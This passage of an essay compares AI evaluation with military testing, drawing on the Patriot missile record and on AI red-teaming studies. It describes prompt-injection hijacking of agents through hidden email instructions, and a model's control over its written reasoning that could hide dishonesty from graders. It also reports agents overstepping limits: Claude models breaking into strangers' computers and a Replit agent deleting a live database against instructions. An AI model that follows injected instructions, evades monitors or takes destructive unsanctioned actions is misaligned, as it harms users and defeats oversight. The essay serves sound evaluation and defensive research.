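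OpenAI seems to be the only company that has published scorecards of this kind, and they cover its own products. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, checked their forecasts of rare failures against larger sets of test queries, not against what happened after a release.

### What the sample leaves out

The main study excluded business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and traffic from other companies' software that runs on OpenAI's models. It also excluded users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Each trial covers a single reply, so it can miss problems that build up over a conversation. In early experiments, however, including several turns didn't improve the forecasts.

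Rare failures are a bigger problem for these forecasts. OpenAI doesn't expect the simulation to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Even if 200,000 simulated replies contain no failures, the 3/n bound rules out only rates above about one in 67,000, at 95% confidence.

The threshold for discovering a new kind of misbehaviour is higher, at about 0.003 per cent, or one conversation in 35,000. The team assumed that its audit of 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations would detect anything that occurred at least ten times. A behaviour at the threshold would occur about 20 times on average, and fewer than ten times in at most one sample in 200. The audit found nothing new. The only new misalignment the researchers know of in this ChatGPT traffic was calculator hacking, which appeared with GPT-5.1. They later found that an audit of simulated replies would have revealed it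 before release, but this is a single success, in hindsight, with a fairly common behaviour.

A disaster that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. If it depends on something older models couldn't do, replaying their conversations may never produce it, however many the developer replays.

The scoring can also mislead, because the same grader produces both the forecast and the outcome. If it misses half of all invented facts each time, the forecast can match the measured outcome exactly even though both rates are half the true one. For dishonest behaviour, the grader also relies on the model's written reasoning, which may become less reliable. In one set of tests, researchers told models to write their reasoning in a particular way, for example without certain words. According to OpenAI, for reasoning of medium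 length, GPT-6 Astra complied 60.9 per cent of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1 per cent. A model with that much control over its reasoning could leave out the evidence the grader needs to detect dishonesty.

### How many Scuds did the Patriot destroy?

OpenAI has a record of every reply it grades, but results were harder to establish in the 1991 Gulf War. The US Army fired Patriot missiles at Iraqi Scuds in front of television cameras, and analysts still argued for years about how many Scuds the Patriots had destroyed.

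On 15 February 1991, President George H. W. Bush told workers at Raytheon, which made the Patriot missile, that Patriots had intercepted 41 of 42 Scuds. The Army later claimed success against about 80 per cent of the Scuds it had engaged over Saudi Arabia and 50 per cent over Israel. In April 1992 it lowered the figures to about 70 and 40 per cent. At a congressional hearing that month, an Army general defended Bush's statement by saying that "intercepted" meant only that a Patriot and a Scud had crossed paths.

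GAO found in September 1992 that no data existed to show conclusively how well the Patriot had performed. The strongest evidence that a Patriot had destroyed a warhead was either Scud debris on radar after the Patriot exploded or a recovered Scud with Patriot fragments or holes in its vital parts. GAO found such evidence in only about 9 per cent of engagements, or roughly four Scuds. The Army had high confidence that the Patriot had destroyed the warhead in about 25 per cent of engagements, but for those without the strongest evidence, GAO found proof only that the Patriot had come close to the Scud.

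The system recorded a probable kill when a Patriot's fuse went off, but this could happen too far from a Scud to destroy it. The Iraqis had modified their Scuds to fly farther, and many broke up as they came down, so a Patriot could hit a piece of the body while the warhead kept falling. The lack of a crater didn't prove a kill either, because the warhead might have landed somewhere nobody looked. The data recorders that American commanders had left switched off could also have helped show whether a warhead was destroyed.

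The 9 per cent is therefore the share of engagements with good evidence of success, not an estimate of the success rate. The Patriot may have destroyed other warheads without leaving such evidence. Theodore Postol and George Lewis of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued that it had destroyed very few, and possibly none. In news footage, they saw Patriots exploding well away from Scuds, which then carried on and blew up on the ground.

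Critics, including Raytheon, replied that news cameras were too slow to judge this. At 30 frames a second, a Scud moving at 2,000 metres a second travels about 67 metres between frames, much more than the distance between a hit and a near miss. This is a good objection to using the film to measure small misses, but a weaker one when the film shows a Scud flying on and exploding. A panel of physicists who later reviewed the dispute did not think the critics had overturned the main finding. The footage doesn't cover every engagement, so it can't establish an exact rate, but it makes the Army's figures hard to believe.

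Even an exact success rate per engagement would have left out the worst failure of the war. The battery at Dhahran, with its clock error, never fired at the Scud that hit the barracks, so the attack didn't count as an engagement.

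## Which lessons from military exercises carry over to AI evaluations?

Before copying military practice, AI testers should ask which parts of it exist only because fleets are expensive to assemble and wars are rare. An AI developer can often rerun the event it wants to understand, as Anthropic did with the transcripts of its models' break-ins, whereas the US Army could not rerun the Gulf War to find out how many Scuds its Patriots had destroyed.

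### How far the comparison holds

Millennium Challenge cost $250 million and ran once. By contrast, more than 400 people in a public competition made over 250,000 attempts to hijack AI agents running on 13 models. Hijacking an agent means making it follow an attacker's instructions. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped analyse the competition.

AI tests are also easier to repeat under the same conditions than wargames. Officers who lose to an ambush in one game will look out for it in the next, but a model with no memory of earlier runs can't learn from them. Testers can change a single sentence in an email and see what difference it makes. They also have a log of every action, though the model's written reasoning may mislead them. And an AI company can observe its agents in use every day, while a navy may wait decades for a battle.

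Other differences make AI systems harder to test. The model may recognise the test, and the report may be out of date within months. Military practice is a poor guide to testing something that changes so fast. In December 2025 GAO found that the Pentagon's policies for its most expensive kinds of weapons programme largely failed to call for repeated testing and regular feedback from users. More usefully, the Department of Defense manual on testing AI advises programme managers to decide in advance what will trigger new tests once a system is in service.

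The opponents in an AI evaluation may also be too weak. Van Riper and Blue's commander were both experienced officers, but the people attacking an AI agent may be less skilled at hacking than the agent is, or than a criminal with a better model. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) had one AI model attack four others and a copy of itself. When they used a more capable model as the attacker, success rates rose overall. An agent that withstands a red team now may therefore still fail against more capable attackers a year later.

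Military lessons about who chooses the conditions and who judges the result concern people's incentives, so they carry over to AI evaluations much better than habits that come from scarcity. AI testers have little reason to copy habits such as running a trial once or scripting it to fit a timetable.

### What AI red teaming borrowed

In the 1980s the US National Security Agency began using teams of mock attackers to test classified systems. After the attacks of September 2001, the Pentagon also set up red teams to challenge its own plans and assumptions. Majumdar and colleagues think AI developers adopted the mock attacks but not this questioning of plans and assumptions. A red team in the broader sense can ask whether anyone should build a system at all, while most AI red teams receive a finished model and try to make it misbehave. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, from CSET, a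 research centre at Georgetown University, reports that some experts consider attacking a model through its prompts more like stress-testing software.

Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) make a related complaint from a cybersecurity perspective in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, drawing on a review of 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on cybersecurity red teaming. All the AI papers described attacks on an AI component, while none of the cybersecurity papers did. But none of the AI papers reported agreeing on terms beforehand or scanning the surrounding software for weaknesses. Real attackers use the easiest way in, so testing an office agent only with prompts may miss the main danger if the agent keeps its passwords in a readable file.

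In their view, AI testers also neglected the threat model, and so put effort into getting chatbots to produce text that anyone could find with a web search. The testers did not adopt the mutual obligations of security work either. A cybersecurity red team and its host agree on rules of engagement, which set the scope, forbid some actions and give the team legal protection. They also agree on who will warn others about a flaw. Researchers who found a way to extract a model's training data told OpenAI, which fixed the flaw, but Google later released models that had it too.

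Published papers are an imperfect guide to practice, because a company's red team may plan carefully and publish nothing. Some researchers also think AI needs separate methods, and that security rules would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field. They have a point, because a programmer can often close a security hole with a small change to the code, but some weaknesses of AI models have no known fix. The threat also differs, since a misaligned agent is more like a disloyal employee than an outside hacker. Majumdar and colleagues, who favour borrowing from cybersecurity, concede that its practices may not transfer.

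The Claude incidents support Sinha and colleagues' view that whole systems need to be tested. The models behaved recklessly, but they could reach strangers' computers only because people had misconfigured the network. Testers who examined only the model or only the network would have missed one of these causes.

### Deciding in advance what to conclude

Before a trial, the organisers should write down the decision it will inform and the conclusion that decision requires. The directive for Millennium Challenge called for a concept to be both demonstrated and assessed, which let people choose a purpose after seeing the result. In War on the Rocks' *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame* (2016), the wargame designer Ellie Bartels advises sponsors who want a number to use something other than a wargame. Red teaming has a similar limit. CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* (2025) points out that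 it can prove a weakness exists but can't guarantee there are none. A developer who needs a failure rate has to sample ordinary use.

One objection to this rule is that the sponsor can no longer pick the most flattering interpretation afterwards. A more serious objection is that the best findings are often ones nobody asked for, such as the failure of Blue's staff to see Red's attack coming. The organisers can still report an unexpected failure as evidence that such a failure can happen, but they need a new trial to confirm an unexpected success, because anyone who looks at enough results will find some that look good by chance.

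### A red team that can win

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* shows how much a red team's freedom to devise new attacks matters. CAISI tested an agent, built on a 2024 version of Claude, in a simulated office. The best of the standard attacks hijacked it 11 per cent of the time. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute then had people devise attacks for that particular model, using some of the office tasks, and tried the attacks on tasks they had held back. The best new attack hijacked the same agent 81 per cent of the time. The model is now old, but any developer who tests only against known attacks risks underestimating how often an agent can be hijacked.

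Skilled attackers are expensive, and the sponsor has to be willing to report a defeat. Bartels tells sponsors to welcome defeat as a sign of a fair game. The strongest objection is that a determined red team nearly always wins eventually, so a win is weak evidence about which of two agents is safer. Testers can address this by recording the time, the number of attempts and the inside knowledge that each win required. An agent that takes two weeks to defeat is safer than one that takes ten minutes. CSET also suggests attacking a version without safeguards to show how much the safeguards help.

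The red team still needs limits, to prevent real harm and to stay within the threat model. The testers should log every limit with an estimate of its effect on the result, as Van Riper did. They should also log the wording of the red team's instructions. Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found instructions ranging from one line to several hundred words. They then rewrote five real sets of instructions to name three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, and used the 45 versions to launch 22,500 attacks. Changing the kind of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, while changing the model under attack shifted them by about 1.31. Attacks succeeded 21.7 per cent of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4 per cent when they didn't, but the five original texts also differed in other ways that might explain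 this.

Van Riper had to guess how much each restriction mattered, but AI testers can often measure it by lifting the restriction in some runs and comparing the results. This takes extra work. Criminals could also learn from a published log which attacks nobody has tried. Feffer and colleagues suggest describing sensitive instructions in general terms. The developer could also show the full log to a regulator or outside reviewer.

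### Who judges, and how

Different people should pay for a trial, design it and judge it. The reason is the same as in wargaming, where sponsors overrule designers, and designers who work as contractors want to please their clients. But separate judging takes a lot of work. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* reports that the judges at one public event worked nonstop through a weekend to assess every submission by hand.

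Another objection is that outside judges know the system less well and may be no more consistent. Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, tested their consistency with methods taken from wargame umpires. Epstein used 378 scripted actions from nine games about the break-in at Hugging Face. Each action succeeded if a die roll was high enough. Epstein kept the rolls fixed and had AI judges decide how high they had to be. Under the "semi-rigid" method, a judge started from the rulebook's number and could adjust it, while under the "free" method, the judge chose the number.

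When the same judge ruled on the same actions again, it changed 3 to 6 per cent of the outcomes under the semi-rigid method and 14 to 16 per cent under the free method. Individual outcomes can change without much effect on the totals. A panel of four AI judges disagreed with the rulebook on 40 outcomes, but the number of successes rose only from 271 to 279. One of the game's published findings depended on 15 rulings, and it shifted every time a judge repeated them.

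A judge who starts from a fixed number will vary less, but may be consistently wrong. Epstein also studied a game made by Epstein's own organisation, and hasn't yet shown that graders of ordinary AI tests behave the same way. Still, the precautions take little extra work. Testers can use fixed checks wherever possible, run the grader twice, and report how many graded items each conclusion depends on.

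### Conditions of use and forecasts

The Mark 14 and the Patriot failed under conditions that their testers had left out, so testers of an AI agent should vary whatever varies in use, including the length of the job, the user's patience and the other software involved. The Department of Defense manual suggests measuring how closely the test data match the environment where the system will work. Every added condition either costs more or leaves fewer runs for the others. The list of conditions will also include only those somebody thought of, which is the strongest objection to relying on it. *Reality Check* (2025) recommends combining red teaming with field testing, to see whether the weaknesses that red teaming finds appear in regular use, and repeating the red teaming as the system changes.

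Testers should also publish a forecast before release and score it afterwards. This rule comes more from OpenAI's deployment simulation than from the armed forces, which seldom fight enough battles to score a forecast. A developer that publishes a forecast risks embarrassment, and perhaps a lawsuit, if it is wrong. The developer may also be tempted to make the forecast come true by choosing easy behaviours or a lenient grader. An outsider should therefore choose the behaviours and the grader before release, then check a random sample of real use. Even an honest forecast of this kind covers only ordinary users, not an attacker looking for the worst case.

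### Treating every test as live

An army clears its firing range because a practice shell can still kill someone. After the Claude incidents, AI testers should likewise assume that an agent can reach the outside world until someone who didn't build the test environment has tried to break out of it and failed. CNAS has argued that the Pentagon should adapt its test safety rules to uncrewed systems, partly because they pose a different risk to human life, and that doing so would make testing more efficient. That makes sense for a drone boat on an empty range, but an agent with an internet connection can reach strangers' computers in seconds.

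Isolation takes time because testers have to build copies of the websites and services the agent would normally use. It also makes the test less realistic and perhaps easier for the agent to recognise. Nobody has fully solved this problem, but a developer can reduce it by following the sealed test with a small release in which people approve risky actions. The Department of Defense manual recommends being able to switch off a system in service or return it to an earlier version, which would help if the release went badly.

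### An office agent, tested twice

Suppose a company wants to sell an agent that reads email, searches shared files, sends messages and deletes files. The product team tests it in 200 simulated scenarios. In each, a user makes an ordinary request, such as for a summary of the week's email, and one of the messages contains hidden instructions to send a confidential file to a stranger. The team takes the attacks from a public list and tries each one once. The agent follows the hidden instructions six times, so the team reports that the agent "resists 97 per cent of attacks".

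That figure covers only known attacks and leaves out accidents. America First Policy Institute's *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security* describes two failures that happened without an attacker. An agent from the start-up Replit deleted a live database in July 2025 despite explicit instructions not to, and another agent began deleting the entire inbox of Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta.

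The redesigned trial starts from the decision of whether the agent may send files outside the company, or delete them, without asking the user. The company commits in writing to two rules. First, if the red team gets even one file out, the agent will need approval to send files outside. Second, the agent will need approval to delete files unless the trial rules out a rate above 100 unwanted deletions per 100,000 ordinary tasks. An outside security firm designs the trial, and a separate group judges it.

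Four people with an attacking model have two weeks to get a marked file to an outside mailbox, which is really part of a sealed copy of the office. They can send emails, share documents and adapt to the agent's responses. They develop their attacks on 100 of the tasks, and the judges then run the best attack up to 25 times on each of the other 100. CAISI found that making 25 attempts raised the average success rate across five kinds of malicious task from 57 to 80 per cent.

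The testers log the restrictions and plan a check on each:

| Restriction | Reason | Likely effect on the result | Check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No stolen staff accounts | The company tests for account theft separately | Leaks look rarer | Allow a stolen account in 100 extra runs |
| Two weeks of work | Budget | Leaks look rarer | Record when the team found each successful attack |
| At most 25 attempts per task | A mail filter would probably notice more | Leaks look slightly rarer | Repeat ten of the tasks 200 times |
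| Simulated colleagues | Nobody real should get hurt | Unknown, since the agent may recognise the test | See whether the model can tell the transcripts from real ones |

To measure accidents, the firm draws 20,000 tasks at random from the records of pilot customers who agreed to this, and replays them in the sealed office. It separately tests rare combinations, such as an impatient user with a job that the agent can't finish within its permissions, but leaves those results out of the failure rate because it chose the situations for their difficulty. The firm also records whether the agent completes its work, since an agent that refused every task would never leak a file. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, the public test on which CAISI built its own, also records this.

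Software checks whether a file has left the office or disappeared. A grader model, run twice, decides whether the user wanted each deletion. People read 500 transcripts, including some that the grader passed. At ten minutes per transcript, the reading takes about 83 hours.

With some invented results, the report could make these claims:

| Result | What the report can claim | What it can't claim |
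| --- | --- | --- |
| Known attacks worked in 6 of 200 scenarios | This version resists most attacks on the public list | That it resists new attacks |
| The best new attack worked on 22 of 100 tasks at the first attempt, and on 61 within 25 attempts | An outsider who can email a user can steal files | How many customers will face such an attack |
| 14 unwanted deletions in 20,000 tasks | About 70 per 100,000 tasks like the pilot customers', with a 95 per cent range of 38 to 117 | The rate for other customers or for the next version |
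| No unrequested changes to who can open a shared folder in 20,000 tasks | Fewer than 15 per 100,000 such tasks, with 95 per cent confidence | That it never happens, or that an attacker couldn't cause it |

Under the company's rules, the agent now needs approval to send files outside or delete them. The estimate of 70 deletions per 100,000 is below the limit of 100, but the range goes up to 117, so the trial hasn't ruled out a rate above the limit. The company could pay for more runs or accept the approval step. It also publishes that estimate as its forecast of how often the agent will propose an unwanted deletion in its first month, and the judges count such proposals in a random sample of real sessions.

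The approval steps change the product, so the company has to test it again. Users who see fifty requests a day may approve them without reading them, so the red team should now try to write an email that makes a dangerous request look routine.
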